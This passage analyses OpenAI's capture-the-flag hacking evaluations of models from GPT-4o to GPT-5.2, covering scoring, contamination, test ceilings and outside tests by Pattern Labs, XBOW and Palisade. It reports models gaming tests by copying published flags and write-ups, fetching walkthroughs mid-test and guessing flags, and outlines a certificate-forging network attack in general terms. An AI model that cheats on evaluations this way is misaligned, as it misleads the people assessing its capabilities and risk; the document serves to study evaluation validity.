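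### GPT-4.5 and the limits of knowledge

GPT-4.5 scored higher than o1 on high-school challenges (53% to 46%) and collegiate ones (16% to 13%), but much lower on professional ones (2% to 13%). Their simple averages across the three tiers are nearly identical, at 23.7% for GPT-4.5 and 24% for o1.

A score of 2% could come from a single lucky rollout. In a hypothetical professional tier of 40 challenges with 16 rollouts each, if only one of the 640 rollouts succeeded, the standard formula would give the model 75% credit for that challenge, or 1.9% for the tier.

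OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. It built the model mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. OpenAI said that scaling up pre-training makes models' knowledge of the world more accurate, and that reasoning training enables them to tackle complex problems.

The CTF scores fit that distinction. Many simple challenges mainly require recognising a familiar flaw, which broad knowledge helps with. Harder challenges may require trying an idea, working out why it failed and combining several partial findings. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 by only 8 points on the high-school tier and 5 on the collegiate tier, but by 19 on the professional tier.

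Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives some further support. Neither model uses long chains of reasoning, and GPT-4.5 scored 34 points higher on high-school challenges but only one point higher on professional ones. The size of the high-school gain is uncertain, because OpenAI gave GPT-4o only ten attempts and an older version of the challenges. But extra attempts and repaired challenges should have helped GPT-4.5 on every tier, so the one-point difference is stronger evidence that it made little progress on professional challenges.

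Reasoning is only part of the explanation. o1-mini was also a reasoning model, but it scored 3.9% on the professional tier in September 2024, on a test that may have limited its score. Reasoning models also had to learn to use the tools.

### Better tool use and longer rollouts

The biggest jump in the record came between o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, and deep research, on 25 February. The best professional score rose from 21% to 47%. On the collegiate tier, deep research scored 55%, compared with 21% for o3-mini and 25% for o1-preview, the previous best. The results for o3-mini and deep research both reflect the updated challenges, so the repairs can't explain the jump. The settings that OpenAI tuned by hand for deep research can't explain it either, because OpenAI used them only for the pre-mitigation version.

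Two months later, OpenAI (2025) attributed the lead of o3 and o4-mini over earlier o-series models to better tool use and long rollouts. That explanation covers both models' lead over o1 and o3-mini, but only o3 also beat deep research, by 7, 13 and 12 points on the three tiers. o4-mini matched deep research on the collegiate tier and trailed it on the other two.

The explanation probably also applies to deep research, which runs on an early version of o3. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks that involved searching the web, running Python code and combining findings from many sources. The training was meant for research, but a model that learns to keep track of a long investigation and recover from dead ends should also be better at CTF challenges.

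Other tests also suggest that poor tool use had been holding earlier models back. Outside testers repeatedly ran into this problem with o1. In a test on an emulated network, OpenAI gave older models partial code for the solution, and they didn't always read it properly. If a model can't reliably read a file or run a command, its CTF score is a poor measure of how much it knows about security.

The part about long rollouts is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't state whether the limit of 60 rounds still applied after o3-mini. If it raised the limit, some of the gain came from giving o3 and deep research more rounds than o1 and o3-mini had. If it didn't, the newer models made better use of the same 60 rounds. OpenAI could have settled this by running o3-mini under the April settings and publishing the score.

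The lead that o3 has over o4-mini is on firmer ground within OpenAI's set, because OpenAI reported them together under the same conditions. o3 was ahead by 9 points on the high-school tier, 13 on the collegiate and 18 on the professional. How far that carries over to other hacking tests is less clear. Pattern Labs, an AI security organisation, tested both models on its own challenges:

| Pattern Labs difficulty | Challenges | Solved by o3 | Solved by o4-mini |
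|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 23 | 23 |

These challenges also covered evading detection and attacking networks, so a different result isn't surprising. But even on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the area closest to OpenAI's CTF set, o4-mini had an average success rate of 34% and o3 had 29%. o3 did better on OpenAI's challenges, but that isn't enough evidence to say it was the better hacker.

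### Which rows can be compared

Comparisons are safest between models for which OpenAI described the challenges and scoring in the same way. Even then, a difference of one or two points is too small to rank the models.

| Rows | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | Sound | Same card, challenges and scoring |
| Deep research and GPT-4.5 | Sound | Cards two days apart, with the same description of the test |
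| Deep research or GPT-4.5 with o3 or o4-mini | Sound for clear gaps | Same scoring, though OpenAI may have made small revisions between February and April |
| o3-mini with any later row | Mostly sound | Updated challenges and twelve attempts, but OpenAI didn't state the later limit on rounds |
| o1-preview (restated) and o1 | Sound for the versions tested | Same card and method, but the o1 was near-final |
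| o1-preview (September) and o1-mini | Sound, given the right version of o1-preview | Same card; the near-final version is about level with o1-mini, while the final one is ahead |
| o1 with o3-mini or any later row | Only for large gaps | Near-final model and older challenges |
| GPT-4o with any other row | Only for large gaps | Ten attempts, 30 rounds and a different list of categories |
| o1-preview (September) or o1-mini with any later row | Only for very large gaps | OpenAI updated its method in December |

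o3-mini scored 32 points higher than o1-mini on the high-school tier, 21 higher on the collegiate and 17 higher on the professional, but the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tested o1-mini before the update that raised o1-preview's collegiate score from 0% to 25%. If the update had raised o1-mini's scores by as many points as the final o1-preview's, o1-mini would have reached about 36%, 25% and 13%. o3-mini would still be well ahead on high-school challenges and somewhat ahead on professional ones, but its 21% on the collegiate tier would be slightly lower than o1-mini's score.

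## Published solutions and web browsing in the deep research results

In February 2025, deep research with web browsing solved 92% of high-school challenges, 91% of collegiate challenges and 70% of professional challenges, compared with 82%, 55% and 47% without browsing. The scores with browsing are higher than o3's two months later, but they are poor evidence of hacking skill because OpenAI found that the model had often looked up the answers.

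### Two routes to a solution

Contamination means that a model has access to solutions to the challenges it is tested on. This raises its score without showing the skill the test is meant to measure.

Players often post write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge, and these may end up in a model's training data. Developers can try to keep them out, but a model that can browse may still find them during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, points out that looking up a solution can contaminate a test even when the challenges came out after the model.

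Both routes were possible with the first challenge set because all its challenges were public. Wallace and colleagues name CSAW, SEKAI and GoogleCTF among the competitions OpenAI drew on, and cite New York University's public database of challenges. Answers to such challenges can be very easy to get. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes an agent that installed the Python package for NYU CTF Bench, loaded a challenge and printed its flag. The package gave access to every flag in the collection.

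Some lookups are legitimate, such as reading a general page about letter-shift ciphers to solve the harder version of the bakery challenge. A player who finds a blog post with the baker's password is copying. OpenAI doesn't count a write-up of a different challenge as contamination. Other cases are harder to judge, such as when a model comes across a partial write-up or the challenge's source code without looking for a solution.

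### The filtered scores

OpenAI identified attempts in which the model had found hints or flags for the challenge it was working on, and removed them. It then compared pass@1 before and after:

| Tier | Pass@1 with browsing | Pass@1 after filtering | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 | 6% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% | 17.8 | 31% |
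| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 11.9 | 40% |

OpenAI used pass@1 because some challenges no longer had twelve valid attempts. Each challenge had 16 rollouts, so removing five left eleven, which is too few for pass@12 but enough for pass@1. As a result, there are no filtered pass@12 scores to compare with the headline 92%, 91% and 70%.

Before filtering, the model with browsing scored almost as well on the collegiate tier as on the high-school tier, although the two were 27 points apart without browsing. Copying would explain this, because a flag from a hard challenge is as easy to copy as a flag from a simple one. Filtering widened the pass@1 gap between the tiers from 6 points to 20.

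The falls also give a rough idea of how often the model found help. If every attempt counts equally, then:

fall in score = f · (s − u)

Here *f* is the share of attempts that OpenAI removed, *s* is the success rate of those attempts, and *u* is the success rate of the rest. The fall is large when the model often finds help and the help makes a big difference. For the collegiate tier to fall by 17.8 points, OpenAI must have removed at least 29% of the attempts, even if every removed attempt had succeeded. The minimum is 14% for the professional tier and 9% for the high-school tier.

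The collegiate score probably fell furthest in points because the model found useful solutions there most often. Solutions could raise the high-school score less, since the model already succeeded in 59% of the remaining attempts. The professional score fell most in proportion because it started lower. It lost 11.9 points from 29.6%, a drop of about 40%, while the collegiate score lost 17.8 points from 56.8%, a drop of about 31%.

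The model may have found help just as often on the professional tier, though. A write-up doesn't guarantee a solve when the attack is complicated to carry out. If only half of the removed professional attempts had succeeded, OpenAI would have removed about 37% of the attempts on that tier.

By the same calculation, at least about half of the successful attempts on each of the two harder tiers involved a hint or a published solution. The scores fell by less than half because OpenAI removed those attempts instead of counting them as failures.

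### Does the filtering show that browsing didn't help?

OpenAI concluded that the model's gain from browsing came mainly from contamination. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model scored higher with browsing than without it.
2. In many of the browsing attempts, it found crucial steps or complete flags in write-ups of the same challenge.
3. Without those attempts, its pass@1 scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other.
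4. Legitimate browsing, such as reading about a technique, therefore added little.
5. So the gain came mainly from published solutions, and the model wouldn't get it on a new challenge.

The first two premises are solid. The step from the third to the fourth is less secure, because two scores within the margin of error can still reflect a real difference. In a hypothetical tier of 40 challenges with 16 attempts each and a success rate near 39%, luck in the attempts alone could produce a gap of about five points between two equally good models, so a real benefit of three or four points from legitimate browsing could easily go unnoticed.

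Filtering also changes the mix of attempts, which can raise or lower the score. Suppose the model solves a challenge by itself in eight of 16 attempts and searches for a write-up only when it gets stuck. If it finds one in each of the other eight, OpenAI removes those attempts and only successes remain, so the filtered score is 100% even though the model's unaided success rate is 50%.

Filtering can also make the score too low. Suppose half of a tier consists of easy challenges with write-ups online, and the model finds the write-up every time, even though it could have solved the challenge alone. Filtering then leaves only the hard half. This second bias is the bigger problem for OpenAI's argument, because it could cancel out a real benefit from legitimate browsing. OpenAI could have checked for it by recalculating the no-browsing scores with the same mix of challenges, but it didn't report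 doing so.

The result also depends on how well OpenAI detected hints. Missed hints would leave the filtered score too high and make browsing look more useful than it was, so they can't explain why OpenAI found no clear benefit. But OpenAI could have hidden a real benefit if it also removed attempts in which the model had only read about similar challenges, which is legitimate research.

Two later experiments strengthen the conclusion. In one, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to solve CTF challenges with a browser and blocked solutions in advance, which avoids the problem of removing attempts afterwards. They had o3 search a few times for every web domain with a write-up or source code for the challenges, then blocked all the domains it found. They also blocked pages containing the flag or the challenge's name, unless the name was a generic security term. They saw no cheating. The model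 didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4%. The 4% figure may slightly understate the value of browsing, since blocked domains can also host useful reference material.

Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing hacking agent and ran it with three models on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 63 cases where the agent copied a flag and eight where it used a write-up. The rise amounts to 62 extra solves across the three models, so these 71 cases could account for all of it, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway.

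Published solutions probably also explain most of deep research's gain, especially the 36 points on the collegiate tier. Legitimate browsing may have contributed some of it.

### Reporting scores without browsing

In April 2025, OpenAI plotted only CTF results without browsing for o3 and o4-mini, explaining that browsing would let the models look up answers. Neither model therefore has plotted scores equivalent to the 92%, 91% and 70% that deep research achieved with browsing.

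A model without a browser can still look up solutions if its Linux machine can reach the internet. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a search of the agency's old test logs for cheating. In at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, the model's solution depended on a flag or walkthrough from the web. The models fetched the pages with ordinary command-line and Python tools. The search found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, so the problem may grow as models become more capable. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had also seen models search the internet for solutions during CTF tests.

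OpenAI seems to have dealt with this in the deep research test. It checked that every challenge was still solvable without browsing and downloaded the necessary software packages beforehand, which suggests that the machine had no open internet connection.

A no-browsing score is a better measure of whether the model can work out an attack. For a risk assessment, the model's skill at finding and adapting known attacks matters too, because an attacker can break into an unpatched server with a published exploit. OpenAI kept the contaminated attempts in its most generous estimate for deep research, and the model still fell short of High.

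### Solutions memorised in training

OpenAI's comparison of deep research with and without browsing can't detect solutions that the model memorised in training. The model had the same training in both conditions, so any memorised solutions could have raised its score in both.

OpenAI avoids reporting scores on challenges it knows it trained on. For example, it left an experimental gpt-oss model's collegiate score out of its August 2025 model card because it had used those challenges as training data. Accidental exposure through blogs and code repositories is harder to detect.

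One way to look for memorization is to ask for the flag without the challenge files. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reveree* with 88 reverse-engineering challenges, giving the models only the descriptions. On the 27 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced two exact flags (7.4%) and got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9%. GPT-5 matched that partial score but produced no complete flags. On the 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model produced a complete flag, and the highest partial-match rate was 3.3%.

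The exact matches are strong evidence of memorisation. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often contain words related to the challenge. A model could guess "rye" in the bakery flag without having seen the flag. A model may also remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag, and this test would miss that.

Benkraouda and colleagues also took challenges that a model had already solved, changed their names or reworded their descriptions, and ran them again. On picoCTF, all three models still solved at least 95%. On NYU CTF Bench, GPT-5 solved 70% of the renamed challenges and 75% of the reworded ones, while Opus 4.7 solved 92% of each.

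Those losses may have little to do with memory. The models had only one attempt at each challenge. If GPT-5 had a 75% chance of solving each of these challenges, it would lose a quarter of them on average in a second run with no changes. The losses were also larger on NYU CTF Bench, where the models recalled almost no flags. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would have shown how much of the loss was luck.

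Lee and colleagues took a simpler approach and told the agent not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. With two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They interpret the drop as a sign of contamination, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge, which is legitimate.

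*AICrypto* (2025) provides some evidence against a large effect from memorisation. It compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that didn't. Models did no better on the first group, and tended to do worse. However, the challenges with official solutions may have been harder, and unofficial write-ups could have reduced the difference between the groups.

In CAISI's logs, all 14 models it analysed, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag without solving the challenge. None of the guesses was right. If these models had memorised many Cybench flags, some guesses should have worked.

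None of these studies tested deep research on OpenAI's own challenges, so they can't show how much of the model's score without browsing came from memory. It seems unlikely that the model recalled flags on a large scale, particularly on the harder tiers. If OpenAI's high-school challenges resemble those in picoCTF, memorised flags are most likely to have helped on the high-school tier, where browsing helped least.

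## The easier tiers' ceiling and the harder challenge set of July 2025

By April 2025, o3 had solved 89% of the high-school tier without browsing, so a better model could have gained at most 11 points there. In July, OpenAI switched to a harder set of challenges, which gave later models more room to improve but made their scores no longer comparable with the earlier ones.

### How to recognise a ceiling

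A test has reached its ceiling when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A high score isn't enough to show this. If three models reliably solved 35, 37 and 39 of 40 challenges, the test would still rank them. The case for a ceiling is strong when three things are true together:

- There is little room above the best score.
- Models that clearly differ in ability get nearly the same score.
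- Most of the remaining failures come from broken tasks, such as a container that won't start, which no amount of skill can fix.

Broken tasks put the highest possible score below 100%. If 5% of a tier's tasks are broken, a model that scores 92% has solved about 97% of the solvable ones.

| | High school | Collegiate |
|---|---|---|
| Room above o3's score | 11 points | 32 points |
| o3's lead over o4-mini | 9 points | 13 points |
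| Failures caused by broken tasks | Probably few | Probably few |

Scores on the high-school tier were close to the ceiling in April 2025 but probably hadn't reached it, since o3 and o4-mini still scored differently. Broken tasks are unlikely to explain many of o3's failures, because OpenAI had checked two months earlier that every challenge was solvable without browsing.

The collegiate tier was not close to its ceiling, since o3 left almost a third of it unsolved. Deep research had scored 91% on it in February, before o3 came out, but only with browsing and largely by finding published solutions, so that score makes the tier look closer to its ceiling than it was.

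Reporting pass@12 also makes scores reach the ceiling sooner. If one model solves a challenge on 25% of its attempts and another on 60%, then over twelve attempts the first has a 97% chance of at least one solve and the second is almost certain to get one. The 35-point difference between them shrinks to three points. OpenAI could have kept the high-school tier useful for longer by also reporting pass@1. On that tier, deep research with browsing scored 29 points lower on pass@1 than on pass@12.

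Even with more room for scores to rise, the high-school tier wouldn't have been relevant to severe cyber risk. Very simple exercises can separate models well but show little about whether those models could attack a defended network. OpenAI had already left this tier out of its risk evaluations for o1, when the best score on it was about 50%.

### The revised challenge set

OpenAI introduced the new challenges on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model in the o3 family that can research a topic, operate a web browser and run code in a terminal. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI added more recent challenges, balanced the types of challenge across the difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or didn't test meaningful cyber skills.

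Recent challenges better reflect current software, and a model is less likely to have seen their solutions in training. They were still public, so OpenAI again focused on results without browsing.

Balancing the types makes the tiers easier to compare. If one tier consisted mostly of cryptography and another mostly of web attacks, a model good at cryptography could score higher on the first even if both were equally difficult.

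Removing trivial tasks lowers scores because models were almost sure to solve them. But this can't account for most of the drop OpenAI reported. For o3's high-school score to fall from 89% to 62% through removals alone, OpenAI would have had to remove about 70% of the tier, even if o3 had solved every removed challenge. The new challenges must have been considerably harder for the models, or OpenAI's expert must have sorted challenges into tiers more strictly.

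The newer challenges may also have been harder for the models because they were less familiar. If o3 had memorised some of the older solutions, it would lose that advantage on newer challenges of the same difficulty. OpenAI didn't report scores for the old and new challenges in a way that would separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

### What "30–50% lower" means

OpenAI wrote that models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the revised set. This could mean a drop of 30 to 50 percent of the original score or a drop of 30 to 50 percentage points. The difference is large, especially for low scores:

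| Model and tier | First set | If percent | If percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high school | 89% | 45–62% | 39–59% |
| o3, collegiate | 68% | 34–48% | 18–38% |
| o3, professional | 59% | 30–41% | 9–29% |
| o4-mini, high school | 80% | 40–56% | 30–50% |
| o4-mini, collegiate | 55% | 28–39% | 5–25% |
| o4-mini, professional | 41% | 21–29% | 11% at most |

OpenAI almost certainly meant percent rather than percentage points. o4-mini scored only 41% on the professional tier, so it couldn't have lost 50 points there. The larger drops might all have been on the easier tiers, but even a 30-point drop would have left o4-mini with 11% on the professional tier, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

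One of those results is OpenAI's CTF score for GPT-5, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives as 27% in August 2025 and compares with a score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The article doesn't name the tier, but it was very probably the professional one, because that is the only tier listed in the contents of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

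In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI put o3 first on the professional tier, so o3 must have scored at least 27%. In July, OpenAI had described ChatGPT agent as slightly below both o3 and o4-mini on that tier. If o4-mini had scored 11% or less, ChatGPT agent would have scored below 11% and been at least 16 points behind o3, too large a gap to call slight. The percent reading fits that description, since o3 could have scored about 30% and o4-mini a little less.

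### Joining the two sets by mistake

On the professional tier, o3 scored 59% in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 27% in August. GPT-5 faced the harder challenge set introduced in July, so its lower score does not show that OpenAI's models had become worse at hacking.

The drop comes almost entirely from the new challenges. OpenAI warned that the new scores weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and it re-ran o3 and o4-mini on the revised set to provide a baseline. If o3 scored 30% on that set, which is a guess consistent with the published descriptions, the new challenges account for 29 of the 32 points and the difference between the models accounts for the other three.

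The same mistake can also make progress look smaller. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, only 17 points above o3's original score but 49 points above GPT-5's score from August.

Cutting all the old scores by the same amount, such as 40%, would not reliably convert them to the revised set, because the size of the drop depends on which challenges a model had been solving. A weak model that had mostly solved the trivial challenges OpenAI removed could lose nearly all of its score, while a stronger model might lose much less. o3 and o4-mini are the only models that OpenAI said it had re-run to link the two sets, so GPT-4o, o1 and the other early models have no equivalent scores on the revised set.

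Here is how the models ranked on the revised set, according to the text of the two cards:

| Tier | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High school | ChatGPT agent slightly below o3 and o4-mini | No result given |
| Collegiate | ChatGPT agent slightly above o3 and o4-mini | ChatGPT agent highest |
| Professional | ChatGPT agent slightly below o3 and o4-mini | o3 highest |

In July, OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent differed little in capability from the earlier models. In August, it reported that gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini performed about equally well and didn't seem to improve on earlier releases.

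### Was GPT-5 really no better at hacking?

OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and it was better at many other tasks, so its lack of improvement on CTF challenges is surprising. Three outside groups also tested GPT-5 on hacking and were more impressed.

**Pattern Labs.** Only this test includes a direct comparison with o3. According to OpenAI, Pattern Labs found that gpt-5-thinking solved several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on challenges that both could solve, and made progress on some hard challenges without finishing them. Next to the results that Pattern Labs had reported for o3 in April, the totals show a modest gain:

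| Difficulty | o3, April 2025 | gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 23 of 36 | 25 of 36 |

Pattern Labs seems to have moved one challenge from easy to medium, though it may also have changed some of the challenges. gpt-5-thinking had an average success rate of 35% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the part of the test closest to OpenAI's CTF set. That was only six points above o3's rate and one above o4-mini's.

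One of the challenges that only gpt-5-thinking solved shows where it may have improved more. The flag was on a computer that regularly read its connection settings from a shared file server, then contacted a web server through a proxy, a machine that relays traffic. The model first attacked the computer directly and failed. It then searched the file server and found the logs, the settings file and the key for creating trusted security certificates. It used the key to make a certificate that let it pose as the real web server. It changed the settings so the computer would connect to the model's own machine. When the computer tried to log in, the model asked it to upload the flag.

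This attack depends on exploring several machines and noticing how they fit together. Most of OpenAI's CTF categories involve a single program, service or encrypted message, so a model could improve at this kind of work without scoring higher in those categories.

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also described GPT-5 as unreliable. The model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't follow it, either because it dismissed it as unlikely to work or because it tried a simpler idea instead. That may not matter much in OpenAI's test, where one successful attempt in twelve is enough, unless the model abandoned the right approach on nearly every attempt.

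XBOW sells an automated system for penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's software with permission to find its weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compares GPT-5 with the company's previous best setup, a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. With GPT-5, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

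In a single run, the GPT-5 agent rediscovered 70% of the vulnerabilities the old agent had found, while the old agent rediscovered only 23% of those the GPT-5 agent had found. The median number of steps to build an exploit fell from 24 to 17.

XBOW has a commercial reason to emphasise what its platform adds, and it chose the benchmark. The comparison also isn't with o3. De Moor and Ziegler say they "didn't get much joy out of o3", which suggests that GPT-5 beat it on the platform, but they give no score for o3.

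Their explanation is that XBOW gives the model tools designed for language models and splits the work among specialised agents directed by a coordinator. These advantages can't explain the whole gain, because the older models ran on the platform too. GPT-5 must have been better than those models, better suited to the platform, or both. De Moor and Ziegler noticed that it wrote unusually long and correct sequences of terminal commands, which combined exploring a target with the next step of the attack.

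**Palisade Research.** Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions:

| Competition | GPT-5's place | Share of teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF Quals | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF Quals | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

At ASIS, GPT-5 finished between two of the best teams in the world. The organisers wrote all the challenges for these events and hadn't published any before, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions.

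These results can be consistent with a professional score of 27% because rank and percentage solved measure different things. GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three competitions. In a hypothetical contest with 25 challenges where most teams solve one or two, a model that solved five would finish near the top with a score of 20%.

The conditions differed too. Reworr and colleagues pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and when ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message. For the three solutions they analyse in detail, they used GPT-5 Pro, which uses extra computing power to reason in parallel. OpenAI's discussion of its CTF results covers only gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

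One of those three solved challenges suits a reasoning model well. Players received 19 signed messages and the signing system's source code, and had to recover the secret key. The system hid each bit of the key with random noise, but the noise flipped the bit only about 42% of the time instead of 50%. The messages provided 760 noisy readings of each bit, of which about 441 should be 1 if the bit is 1, and about 319 if it is 0. If the readings are independent, luck typically shifts these counts by about 14, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

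GPT-5 Pro solved this in 35 minutes. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved it, and their median time was almost six hours. The hard part was spotting the bias and working through the algebra. The model didn't have to explore an unfamiliar network or keep track of a long series of failed attacks.

### Explaining the flat result

Luck could hide a small improvement. Suppose a professional tier had 40 challenges, and a model solved ten of them on only 5% of its attempts. With 16 rollouts, luck on those ten alone would typically shift the model's pass@12 score by about three points, and two equally good models would typically score nearly five points apart. GPT-5 could therefore have been slightly better than o3 and still scored slightly lower. But luck is unlikely to hide an improvement as large as the 24 points XBOW reported.

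The harness could also obscure what the models can do. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures on CTF challenges and cyber ranges had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, and gave up too early or guessed. If GPT-5 had similar trouble in OpenAI's test, its score would partly reflect how well it handled the setup. OpenAI presumably tested o3 with a similar setup, but the same harness can suit one model better than another.

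OpenAI noticed something similar on its cyber range, where gpt-5-thinking-mini beat the larger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. The shorter runs probably didn't lower its scores much on CTF challenges, where the two models scored about the same.

Safety training is another possible cause. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", so the model may answer in general terms instead of refusing when a request could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. In an agent test, this could look like the "soft refusals" that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes, in which gpt-oss-120b sometimes explained how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps. OpenAI didn't report that GPT-5 did this on its CTF set. Soft refusals probably weren't the main problem, because the outside testers got GPT-5 to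 carry out attacks, and Palisade's prompt was only a few sentences long.

The choice of challenges matters as well, because difficulty for people only roughly predicts difficulty for models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives several models' results on Cybench, whose difficulty ratings are based on human solve times. gpt-oss-120b solved 64.3% of the easy tasks, 11.1% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, but some other models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Two sets of "professional" challenges could therefore rank o3 and GPT-5 differently, even if human experts found both sets equally hard.

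The best evidence that GPT-5 was capable of more is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published on 15 September, less than six weeks after the GPT-5 card. It covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks. Part of that training taught the model to keep running tests until its code passed. OpenAI reported "significant improvement" on its CTF and cyber range tests, although the model stayed below High.

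GPT-5-Codex's improvement suggests that the original GPT-5 had much of the necessary knowledge but was limited by its persistence and tool use, though GPT-5-Codex may have learned new skills in that training. OpenAI published no scores with the addendum, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Elicitation and the harness therefore seem the most likely reasons for the flat result, and the choice of challenges seems to explain much of the contrast with Palisade's result. GPT-5 was probably a somewhat better hacker than o3 when it had good tools and some help, but OpenAI was right that it performed no better in the company's own test.

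### The last results for all three tiers

The ChatGPT agent card is the last one in which OpenAI discussed results for all three tiers. Over the following five months, it narrowed its reporting to the professional tier:

| Card | Date | Tiers discussed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High school, collegiate and professional |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Collegiate and professional |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Collegiate and professional |
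| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | None named |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Professional |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Professional |

In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting high-school results because the challenges were "too easy to meaningfully provide signal on cybersecurity risks". Wallace and colleagues did include that tier in their research paper on gpt-oss, and wrote that the model performed well on it.

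In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI wrote that it had historically reported three levels but would now focus on professional challenges, because models had become more capable and it had invested in more rigorous tests. The word "now" is a little misleading, since OpenAI had already listed only the professional tier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier. The GPT-5.2 card's overview of cyber tests labels the CTF entry "Professional", but the description beside it still mentions all three levels.

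OpenAI's comment in the gpt-oss card that the high-school tier was too easy suggests that models had reached a ceiling on it again, but that depends on which challenges OpenAI used. If models scored 30 to 50 percent lower on the revised set, o3's high-school score in July was between 45% and 62%, which left plenty of room for improvement. In that case, near-perfect scores could hardly be the reason OpenAI called the tier too easy a month later. It could have meant that the challenges were too simple to matter for severe risk, as it had apparently decided for o1.

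Alternatively, OpenAI may have tested gpt-oss on the first challenge set, where o3 had scored 89%. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they used the cybersecurity tests from the o3 card, which suggests the first set. But they also used five cyber range scenarios, and OpenAI had only two until it expanded the range for the GPT-5 card. So their description is too imprecise to show which CTF challenges they used.

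The collegiate tier was probably close to its ceiling by the end of 2025. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of the professional challenges in the revised set. OpenAI didn't publish its collegiate score, but in the first set every model since deep research had scored higher on collegiate challenges than on professional ones. If the same order held in the revised set, the model's collegiate score was above 76%, and perhaps well above.

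## The professional tier as evidence for a risk rating

By late 2025, the professional tier was the only one for which OpenAI still reported CTF scores. It compared the score with a threshold for High cyber capability but didn't publish the threshold, so readers have to infer from the ratings how much a given score counted.

### Indicators without published numbers

For o1, the Preparedness team used indicators to link test results to possible risk levels, and the Safety Advisory Group then chose the level. OpenAI listed the three tiers as separate tests but noted in a footnote that the high-school subset was "not used in any risk evaluations". o1's 13% on each of the two harder tiers therefore counted toward its rating, but its 46% on the high-school tier did not.

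Leaving out the easiest tier makes sense, because a test result is good evidence of a dangerous capability only if a dangerous model is much more likely to produce it than a harmless one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has reached High. With invented probabilities for passing each tier, the reviewer's estimate would change like this:

| Result | Probability if the model is High | Probability if it isn't | Reviewer's new estimate |
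|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the high-school tier | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| Passes the professional tier | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| Fails the professional tier | 5% | 80% | 0.7% |

If *a* is the probability in the second column and *b* the one in the third, the new estimate is 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*). A pass on the high-school tier hardly changes the estimate, because almost every model passes. A pass on the professional tier would also become poor evidence if more of the weaker models passed that tier. If 80% of the models below High passed, a pass would raise the estimate only from 10% to 12%.

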